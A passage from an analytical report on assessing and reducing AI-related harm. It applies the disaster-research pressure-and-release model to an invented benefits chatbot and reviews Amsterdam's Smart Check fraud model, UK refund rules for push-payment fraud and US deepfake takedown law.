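The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It too treats risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude. It warns that a system whose predictions are balanced between groups may still be inaccessible to disabled people or people affected by the digital divide. It also describes "systemic bias", which can exist in an organisation's habits or in society at large. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a root cause, but the framework doesn't specifically ask users to trace it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's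 references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

| Instrument | What it covers on vulnerability | What it covers on causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on exploitation | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Nothing |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Categories of people likely to be affected | Nothing |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A yes-or-no question, plus duration and reversibility | The department's reasons for automating |
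| NIST framework | Affected groups, including people shut out of a system | Systemic bias, in general terms |

### A worked example

The seven steps below are an original proposal based on the PAR model. They are not a published method, and nobody has tried them on a real system.

In the invented example, an agency pays a housing benefit of 300 euros a month. Every year 100,000 people used to phone it to find out whether they qualified. The agency has now replaced the phone line with a website assistant built on a large language model. The assistant sometimes misstates the eligibility rules.

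The agency might not have to assess this assistant under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk category for benefits covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible, and an assistant that only explains the rules may fall outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude a similar assistant, which answers new employees' questions, from the recruitment category because it doesn't affect their access to work. But a wrong explanation of a benefit can easily affect someone's access to it. If the assistant collected a claimant's income and rent and told her whether she qualified, it would be hard to argue that it wasn't evaluating her eligibility.

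**1. Name the hazard and its owner.** "The assistant makes mistakes" is too vague, because different mistakes do different kinds of damage. A woman wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, which leaves her with no refusal letter and nothing to appeal against. A man wrongly told that he needn't report a new job will collect too much benefit and have to pay it back later. Each mistake needs its own sheet, and the rest of this example follows the woman's.

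The owner is the agency, whose head of customer services chose the assistant and can switch it off. The sheet also lists the supplier, because the supplier can change the underlying model. It also records that the agency bought the assistant because closing the phone line saved 2 million euros a year. This reason belongs to the second chain of causes, the one that leads to the hazard.

To estimate how often the assistant wrongly turns people away, staff ask it 2,000 questions with known answers, covering a realistic mix of circumstances. They word half of the questions as an official would and half as claimants with limited command of the language do. The assistant makes this error on 10 of the first thousand questions and 30 of the second.

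**2. List who is exposed, including people who don't use the system.** Of the 100,000 former callers, 90,000 now use the assistant. The other 10,000 have no internet connection, can't type well enough or don't trust the assistant. Its error rate doesn't count them because they never use it, but replacing the phone line has cut them off. To find them, the agency can search its old call logs for the numbers of people who haven't been in touch since. It phones 400 of them and finds that 20, or 5 per cent, qualify for the benefit and haven't claimed it.

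**3. Describing unsafe conditions by group.** The assessment should group people by the circumstances that make a wrong answer more harmful, which may cut across categories such as age or sex. Here the main circumstance is whether a person can check the assistant's answer. Among the users, 75,000 write the official language well and know someone who understands the rules, and they discover a wrong answer after a month on average. The other 15,000 take eight months. Non-users who qualify lose a whole year's benefit.

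| Group | People | Wrongly miss out in a year | Months lost each | Total loss | Loss per person in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who can check an answer | 75,000 | 750 (1%) | 1 | €225,000 | €3 |
| Users who can't | 15,000 | 450 (3%) | 8 | €1,080,000 | €72 |
| Former callers who don't use it | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 12 | €1,800,000 | €180 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,700 | 6.1 | €3,105,000 | €31 |

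**4. Trace the dynamic pressures.** Two of the town's three advice centres closed after the council cut their grants, so fewer claimants have anyone to ask. Parliament has changed the eligibility rules four times in two years, and the documents the assistant uses are out of date. The assessor should write down the pressures she expects before she looks for them, then check whether fewer people miss out in a nearby town that kept its advice centres.

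**5. The assessors record the root causes and who could change them.** One possible root cause is that, by law, only people who claim the benefit receive it, although tax and rent records would identify many of those who qualify. Parliament could change that. Another possible cause is a long-standing suspicion of people who claim benefits, which may make them reluctant to ask again after being told no. No single body could change this, and the sheet should record that.

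**6. Adding people's existing capacities.** Volunteers at the library help people fill in forms, and a migrants' association runs a group chat where members compare the answers they have received and may discover a mistake in two months rather than eight. If the library plans to cut its opening hours, the sheet should include that too, because the cut would remove a capacity the agency relies on without paying for it.

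Officials are unlikely to know about the group chat unless they talk to claimants. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the European assessment, points to a recital of the AI Act that suggests involving the people affected, though Article 27 itself doesn't mention this. The assessor should let claimants describe the last time they needed help from the agency before she brings out a form with headings. Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, argue that ready-made categories can narrow what an inquiry finds. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people feel a problem before they can state it. Their objection applies equally to the PAR model's three layers.

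**7. The assessor attaches evidence and a confidence level to each entry.** "High" could mean that somebody measured what the entry claims or that a document proves it, "medium" that several independent people reported it, and "low" that it is only plausible. Each cause needs two confidence ratings, one for whether it happened and one for whether it contributed to the harm.

| Step | Entry | Evidence | Confidence |
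|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Assistant wrongly turns away 1,200 users a year | 2,000 test questions | High for the test, medium for real conversations |
| Owner | Agency; supplier controls the model | Contract | High |
| Exposure | 90,000 users and 10,000 former callers | Call logs, 400 phone calls | High for the numbers, medium for the 5% |
| Unsafe conditions | 15,000 users can't check an answer | Interviews, library volunteers | Medium |
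| Dynamic pressures | Advice centres closed; rules changed four times | Council budget, statute book | High that it happened, medium that it contributed |
| Root causes | Law pays only those who claim | Statute book | High that it is so, medium that it contributes |
| Root causes | Suspicion of people who claim | Interviews, old speeches | Medium that it exists, low that it contributes |
| Capacities | Library volunteers, migrants' group chat | Visits | Medium |

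The 5 per cent gets only a medium rating for two reasons. With 400 calls, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 7 per cent, or 300 to 700 people missing out. Some of those people also wouldn't have claimed even with the phone line open. If the agency had closed the line one district at a time, it could have compared claims in districts with and without it. Without that comparison, it would probably not notice the missing claims. If it normally gets 25,000 new claims a year, losing 500 is a drop of 2 per cent, which could pass for ordinary variation.

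### What a risk score misses, and what the sheet misses

Suppose the agency had instead used a common kind of risk score, which rates probability and severity from one to five and multiplies them. About 1.3 per cent of users get a wrong "no", so the agency rates the probability at two. It assumes that people will check the answer and lose about a month's benefit, so it also rates the severity at two. The score is 4 out of 25, which most organisations would call low. Under the same assumptions, 1,200 people lose 300 euros each, a total of 360,000 euros, or 12 per cent of the 3.1 million in the table.

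The money is missing because the agency assumed that everybody could check an answer and left out the people who never use the assistant. Scoring each group separately, including non-users, would correct both errors, but assessors can calculate a score without looking for those groups, and the score includes nothing about advice centres or out-of-date documents. The scales also contain hidden value judgements. If one means an inconvenience and five means losing a home, the agency is treating a lost home as equal to five inconveniences.

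The PAR sheet is itself poorly suited to large, rare failures that affect everyone alike. Suppose 60,000 claimants must renew every year, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty update makes the assistant give all of them the wrong deadline. Each would lose a month's benefit, 18 million euros in all. The expected loss is 900,000 euros a year, nearly as much as the 15,000 users who can't check an answer lose now. Someone working from interviews with claimants would probably not think of this failure, since it hasn't happened. Even if she did, she would have little to write in the layers, because almost everyone would miss the same deadline for the same reason.

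The sheet also doesn't require an entry's length to match the size of the harm. An assessor might fill a page on the history of one neighbourhood where the assistant misleads 12 people, because a local historian has documented it well. With numerical estimates of size, the agency can compare two suppliers, or set a threshold above which a person has to take the decision, as in Canada. The agency therefore needs these estimates as well as the entries on causes, and both appear in the table of groups.

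### Ready-made measures of vulnerability

Interviewing claimants is slow, so an agency might prefer to look up how vulnerable its clients are in an index such as Cutter's social vulnerability index. She and her colleagues decided whether each census factor made a county more or less vulnerable, then added the factors with equal weight to get one score. A simpler index from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks every neighbourhood against the others on 16 census measures, such as poverty, crowded housing and lack of a car, and adds up the ranks.

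Both score a place's vulnerability only relative to other places. Spielman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can matter a lot when they calculated Cutter's index for the same places from the same data in several ways and got very different results. They also found that a rise in a harmful condition such as unemployment often lowered a place's vulnerability score, and they warned against using the index to make policy.

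The indices predict some losses better than others. In 2017, Bakkensen and colleagues compared five American indices of vulnerability or resilience with disaster records from the south-eastern states. Four had the expected relationship with property damage, but only three did with deaths and only three with disaster declarations. In 2019, Rufat and colleagues tested four vulnerability models against the effects of Hurricane Sandy, allowing for how badly each area had flooded. The models were best at explaining how many people applied for housing assistance and poor at explaining property loss. The PAR model would lead one to expect this, as wealthy people have more property to lose and less need of assistance. An index that is useful for one outcome can therefore be misleading for another.

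For AI harm, the first problem is what goes into the index. Here are invented percentile ranks for two places. A higher number means more residents have the trait.

| Measure | Retirement town | Migrant suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 95 | 10 |
| Mobile homes | 90 | 15 |
| Households without a car | 70 | 60 |
| Poverty | 55 | 75 |
| Limited command of the language | 10 | 95 |
| Average | 64 | 51 |

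The average puts the retirement town first, which is sensible for a hurricane. Mobile homes and cars are irrelevant to the risk from the agency's assistant giving wrong answers, and an average of poverty and language alone gives the suburb 85 and the town 32.5. But closing the phone line puts people who aren't online at most risk, and they may well be in the retirement town, so the agency's decision needs two different rankings.

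Some traits even raise the risk from natural hazards but lower it from AI systems, or the reverse. An internet connection helps people get a storm warning in time, but it also exposes them to chatbots and fraudsters. Old age is a danger in a heatwave, but in the British laboratory's test of police face search, people in their twenties got far more wrong matches than those over 41. An index made for floods can still help an agency decide where to start interviewing, but it shouldn't supply the scores, especially since it describes neighbourhoods and the assistant deals with individuals.

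### Limits of the procedure

Even without numbers in the upper layers, the sheet depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which groups get a row and whether three interviews count as "medium". Two assessors could disagree on either, so the agency should have a second person fill in the sheet independently and publish any differences.

Many of the causes are beyond the agency's control. It can't reopen the council's advice centres or rewrite the law on claiming. Listing these causes could give the agency an excuse, but recording who could change each one limits this, because the same sheet also lists the agency's own decisions to close the phone line and leave the documents out of date.

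Data on sensitive traits is a harder problem. To learn whether the assistant misleads disabled people more often, the agency has to know which users are disabled. The 2026 regulation widened the legal basis for this. Article 4a of the AI Act now allows organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, to process sensitive data such as health or ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be good enough. They must also restrict access, share the data with no one else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require them to process this data.

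Checking whether error rates differ clearly fits that purpose. Finding out how much an error harms a disabled person may not, because that concerns her circumstances rather than bias in the system. Savings, rent arrears and fluency aren't among the EU's special categories of data, but a list of claimants with no savings would still be dangerous in an agency that investigates fraud. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used its blacklist when building risk models. An anonymous survey of a few hundred people would give the assessor the information she needs without creating such a list.

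The largest doubt is whether any assessment changes what an organisation does. Article 27 requires an organisation to carry out the assessment and notify the regulator, but not to change or abandon a system because of the result. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Its evidence comes from interviews, which show what people don't know more reliably than how many people don't know it.

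Environmental impact assessments have a much longer record, since the United States introduced them in 1970. In a 2007 review, Jay and colleagues concluded that these assessments had relatively limited influence on development decisions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a more recent warning. It requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found 18 published audits. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit might mean that an employer had broken the law, had no such software or had concluded that the law didn't apply.

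None of these studies tested a sheet that includes causes. Such a sheet could do worse, since it takes longer to fill in and many of its findings concern other people's budgets. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, has been recruiting organisations to try the draft European template on their own systems. It could give half of them the extra questions on non-users, causes and capacities, then see after a year which half had changed its systems more and which had foreseen more of the complaints it received.

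## Which measures would release the pressure?

Several governments and the city of Amsterdam have tried to ease the pressure at different points, and before-and-after figures exist for some of these attempts. Amsterdam started with the hazard, which was its own software.

### A fairer fraud model in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials expected it to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

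Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier claims. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, but they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which could reflect the investigators' prejudices. The city tested it at the request of journalists, who published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

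| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That was sensible, since this measure counts the innocent people investigated as a share of everyone in the group who applied, but it leaves out how much an investigation harms each of them.

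No adjustment could have made the two groups equal in every row. The figures imply that the people who labelled these data judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications to deserve investigation, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. Flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants requires a higher threshold for flagging any non-Dutch applicant. The remaining flags are then correct even more often, which widens the gap in the last row.

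The original model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. The team tried to remove this bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Faulty applications from people with Western nationalities counted for more, and faulty ones from people with non-Western nationalities for less, with the opposite weights for sound applications. The new weights almost closed the gap between the two groups, but they widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and everyone else.

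From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, but was no better at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have solved that problem but not necessarily the bias.

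Some of the new bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men. A 22 per cent gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the responsible city official stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates it had spent about 535,000 euros.

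Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers. The city had also tested them and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. According to Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, nobody tried to correct that bias systematically. Still, testing let Amsterdam find the faults in its own model within months and stop using it, whereas the Dutch tax authority used its risk model for years before the regulator exposed its use of nationality.

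### Screening fewer people

A city can also reduce exposure by checking fewer people, however it chooses them. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant. If investigators now check about 7 in 100, the change of policy has spared the other 93 a visit, which is a far larger reduction in exposure than anyone expected from Smart Check.

The software scored all applicants, so it again exposed everyone, though less intrusively. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot scored nearly 1,600 people to look for about 48 fraudulent applications. This comparison is slightly unfair to the city, which was also looking for honest mistakes that could later leave a claimant in debt.

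Another approach is to give people a right to a human decision. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in 2018, it included a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. This helps people whose benefits a program stops automatically. It does less for people a program flags for investigation, because officials can say that a person made the decision. The Amsterdam tests also show that human screening can be biased, in that case against different people than the software was.

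Amnesty International and some Dutch welfare recipients would keep AI out of these decisions altogether, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the Eindhoven researcher Hilde Weerts calls the question difficult and argues that preventing discrimination means dealing with its deeper causes. Officials can check whether an agency has obeyed a ban much more easily than whether it has kept a promise to use a system fairly.

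### Making payment firms refund victims of fraud

Governments can change who bears the loss from a hazard even when nobody can find the person responsible, as with most fraud. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Victims don't have to show whether the criminal used AI, which few could do.

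Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the share of lost money that firms returned rose from 54 per cent before the rule to 65 per cent after it. The annual value of this fraud also fell about 21 per cent, or £73 million, below its 2023 level. Extra checks and paperwork cost the firms £44 million to £56 million a year.

Official figures can make the improvement look larger. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost between October 2024 and March 2026, while the banking trade body reported 61 per cent for 2024. The PSR warns against comparing the two directly, because the 88 per cent leaves out claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics included all confirmed fraud in both periods, so its rise of 11 percentage points is the better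 measure.

The rule's effect on fraud is harder to measure because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on the finding that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52 and 94 per cent. But firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. The better evidence is that firms said the rule had led them to add or speed up checks, though they gave other reasons too.

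Some criminals seem to have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on these rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase equals about half of the fall in domestic fraud, but the two figures use different dates and nobody knows how much of the rise the rule caused. Some firms also told the evaluators that concentrating on the fraud the rule covers had taken staff and money away from fighting other types.

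The refund still depends on where the victim banks. Refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, partly because firms recorded their cases differently. Firms may also keep back up to £100 per claim, so a victim may get back only £50 of a £150 loss but £9,900 of a £10,000 loss. Customers a firm considers vulnerable are exempt from this deduction and from the requirement to have been careful, but firms classed from 2 to 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable. One bank could therefore exempt a recently widowed man from both rules while another judged him careless.

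So far there is little sign that such a rule makes people take less care because they expect a refund, which is the obvious objection to it. Firms refused about 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, though some firms said the test was hard to apply.

### Knowing that a right exists

In a survey from January 2025, only 24 per cent of British consumers knew about the refund rule, and only half of victims of this kind of fraud asked for their money back. The 65 per cent that firms return is a share of the fraud they know about, so it leaves out people who never claim.

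If victims who don't claim lose as much as those who do, victims get back about £32.50 of every £100 lost, compared with £27 before the rule. If three-quarters of victims claimed, they would get back about £49. Getting more people to claim could therefore help more than the rise in the refund rate has. The gain would be smaller if people mostly fail to claim small losses. A bank could test whether telling customers about the rule leads more of them to claim by writing to a random half of its customers and counting the claims from each half over the following year.

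Notice matters in other systems too, but the person who receives it has to act on it. Automatic steps, such as the independent review in Medicare Advantage, avoid this. Similarly, a bank that discovers an account used to collect stolen money could contact the people who paid into it before any of them complain.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, and Toeslagen's staff could not give any. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose predictions are easier to explain, which makes it possible to give reasons. But the pilot measured errors and provided no evidence on whether reasons help applicants challenge a flag.

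Amsterdam's benefit recipients had some influence as a group. After the Participation Council objected, the city improved the system by cutting the number of characteristics in the model and removing age. The council called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, but only elected politicians could stop it, and the city went ahead.

### Two days to take an image down

When a classmate posts a fake nude picture of a woman, her recovery depends on how quickly the copies disappear. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), a team led by Qiwei Li tested how X handles reports of such pictures by posting 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people. They reported 25 under copyright law, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, which was not backed by law, and X had removed none of them after three weeks.

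The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, gives legal force to the other kind of report. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). A platform that fails to comply faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms, all of which except Apple's App Store had some kind of reporting route by the law's deadline. Some routes were hard to find, and Bluesky's was open only to people with an account. In search results, ads for paid removal services can push the free official forms further down the page.

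We have much less evidence on whether platforms remove the images. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates can't see how platforms decide what to remove. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people on what to do when a platform misses the deadline. Researchers could repeat Li's test on X, and on platforms where they have no copyright claim to rely on.

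The law also leaves much of the work to victims. In Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), Li points out that they still have to search for the pictures, report them and start again when the pictures reappear on another site. A woman who never learns of a picture can't request its removal. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, goes further in one respect by also obliging companies to stop people from uploading a removed image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

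Quick removal can harm people whose posts are lawful. A platform risks a large fine if it wrongly leaves one image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful post in good faith. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal and doesn't punish false requests. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University fears that people will use the Act against trans people and against sex workers who consented to their pictures. Automatic removal with a quick appeal afterwards would still protect victims within two days.

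In the United States, the FTC has also targeted the source of fake nude images by sending warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from people in photographs. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. The British law criminalises nudification tools.

Closing one site may only move the activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images, shut down in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down bill. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared posting in the fake-image sections of three other forums with posting in their other pornographic sections. On all three, posting of fake images rose above the level expected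 from the other sections.

Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with the closure. On one forum it began before the bill passed. Image generators were also making fake pictures easier to produce, which would not have affected the other sections in the same way. The data stop in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything. The study is good evidence that a new law and one closure didn't reduce the number of fake images on these forums, but it can't show what the removal duty has done.

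### Changing the rules behind the software

Suspicion of claimants has long shaped Dutch welfare law, and winning individual cases hasn't always changed that. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, learned that a neighbour who worked at the welfare office had been secretly recording visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits on the theory that he might be supporting her. She won in court, but investigators kept wide powers over other claimants. According to Amnesty International, the Netherlands tightened its sanctions for benefit fraud after the political debates of the 1980s and 1990s, and the childcare benefit inherited these rules when it began in 2005.

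The highest administrative court's 2019 decision to drop the all-or-nothing recovery rule had a much wider effect because it applied to every parent. A change in recovery law also applies to decisions made with future software.

Amsterdam couldn't make a change like that on its own. A city spokesperson said Amsterdam had tried to trust people and not punish mistakes, but that national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". At best, Smart Check could have spread wrongful investigations more evenly, but national law would still have determined what happened to people whose applications contained errors.

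A government can also change what it uses the software to find. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The technology could be much the same, but errors would do far less harm, since a person wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter about a benefit instead of a visit from an investigator. Nobody tested the idea in Amsterdam, and claimants with good reason to distrust the city might not welcome the letter.

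Liability for losses affects what organisations buy. Before 2024, a British payment firm that received stolen money had little financial reason to look for it, because others bore the loss. Frontier Economics found that the commercial case for anti-fraud technology grew stronger once receiving firms owed half of each refund. A welfare agency that had to compensate everyone it wrongly flagged would have a similar reason to ask a supplier about false positives before signing a contract.

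### Switch it off, or help the people it harms?

Some disaster researchers warn against focusing on the event that triggers a disaster. They use the term "disaster risk creation" for decisions that put people in danger or make them poorer, such as allowing houses on flood plains or moving villagers to make way for a dam. In their view, governments that fix triggers can appear to be acting on disasters while their other policies make people vulnerable to the next one. Amsterdam's experience supports this, because the investigations and the national rules stayed the same when the city went back to using caseworkers.

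The opposing argument is that people can switch off an AI system, so it would be perverse to spend years making claimants resilient to it. Focusing on claimants' poverty can also give the organisation responsible an excuse.

How much each approach would achieve depends partly on what share of people's troubles the system causes. In an invented town, 1,000 families have no savings. Every year 90 of them suffer a shock such as illness or a lost job, and a fraud check wrongly stops the benefits of another 10. Half the families in each group lose their homes.

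| | Evictions now | After withdrawing the software | After a hardship fund that halves evictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly stops 10 families' benefits | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Software wrongly stops 270 families' benefits | 180 | 45 | 90 |

With 10 wrongful stops, the disaster researchers have the better case, since the fund prevents five times as many evictions as withdrawing the software. With 270, withdrawal prevents more. The fund always halves the harm, so withdrawal does more whenever the software causes more than half of the shocks. Robodebt reached so many people that it resembled the second row much more than the first. Withdrawal is also quicker, since a government needs time to raise money for a fund.

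The case for acting on the hazard of fake sexual images is strong, even though nobody can withdraw every app that makes them. A girl's savings or education won't stop a classmate from making a picture. The double standard that makes the picture so damaging deserves attention, but she can't wait decades for it to fade. The case for acting on the hazard is largely the same for fraud. Warning one group of customers may send criminals to another. A bank that blocks suspicious payments protects all its customers, although criminals can still move to payments it doesn't check.

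The case for reducing vulnerability is stronger for chatbots and mental distress because researchers don't yet know how much harm chatbots cause. Shorter waits for therapy would help people in crisis even if chatbots turned out to be harmless. Developers could still take simple precautions, such as making a chatbot less likely to agree with a user's delusions.

Reducing people's vulnerability excuses the maker of an AI system only if somebody else pays for it. British payment firms don't commit the frauds, but they control the transfers and now bear much of the loss. A welfare agency could likewise pay for the hardship fund out of what its software saves. If the agency then pointed out how poor its claimants were, that would be a reason to make the fund larger.
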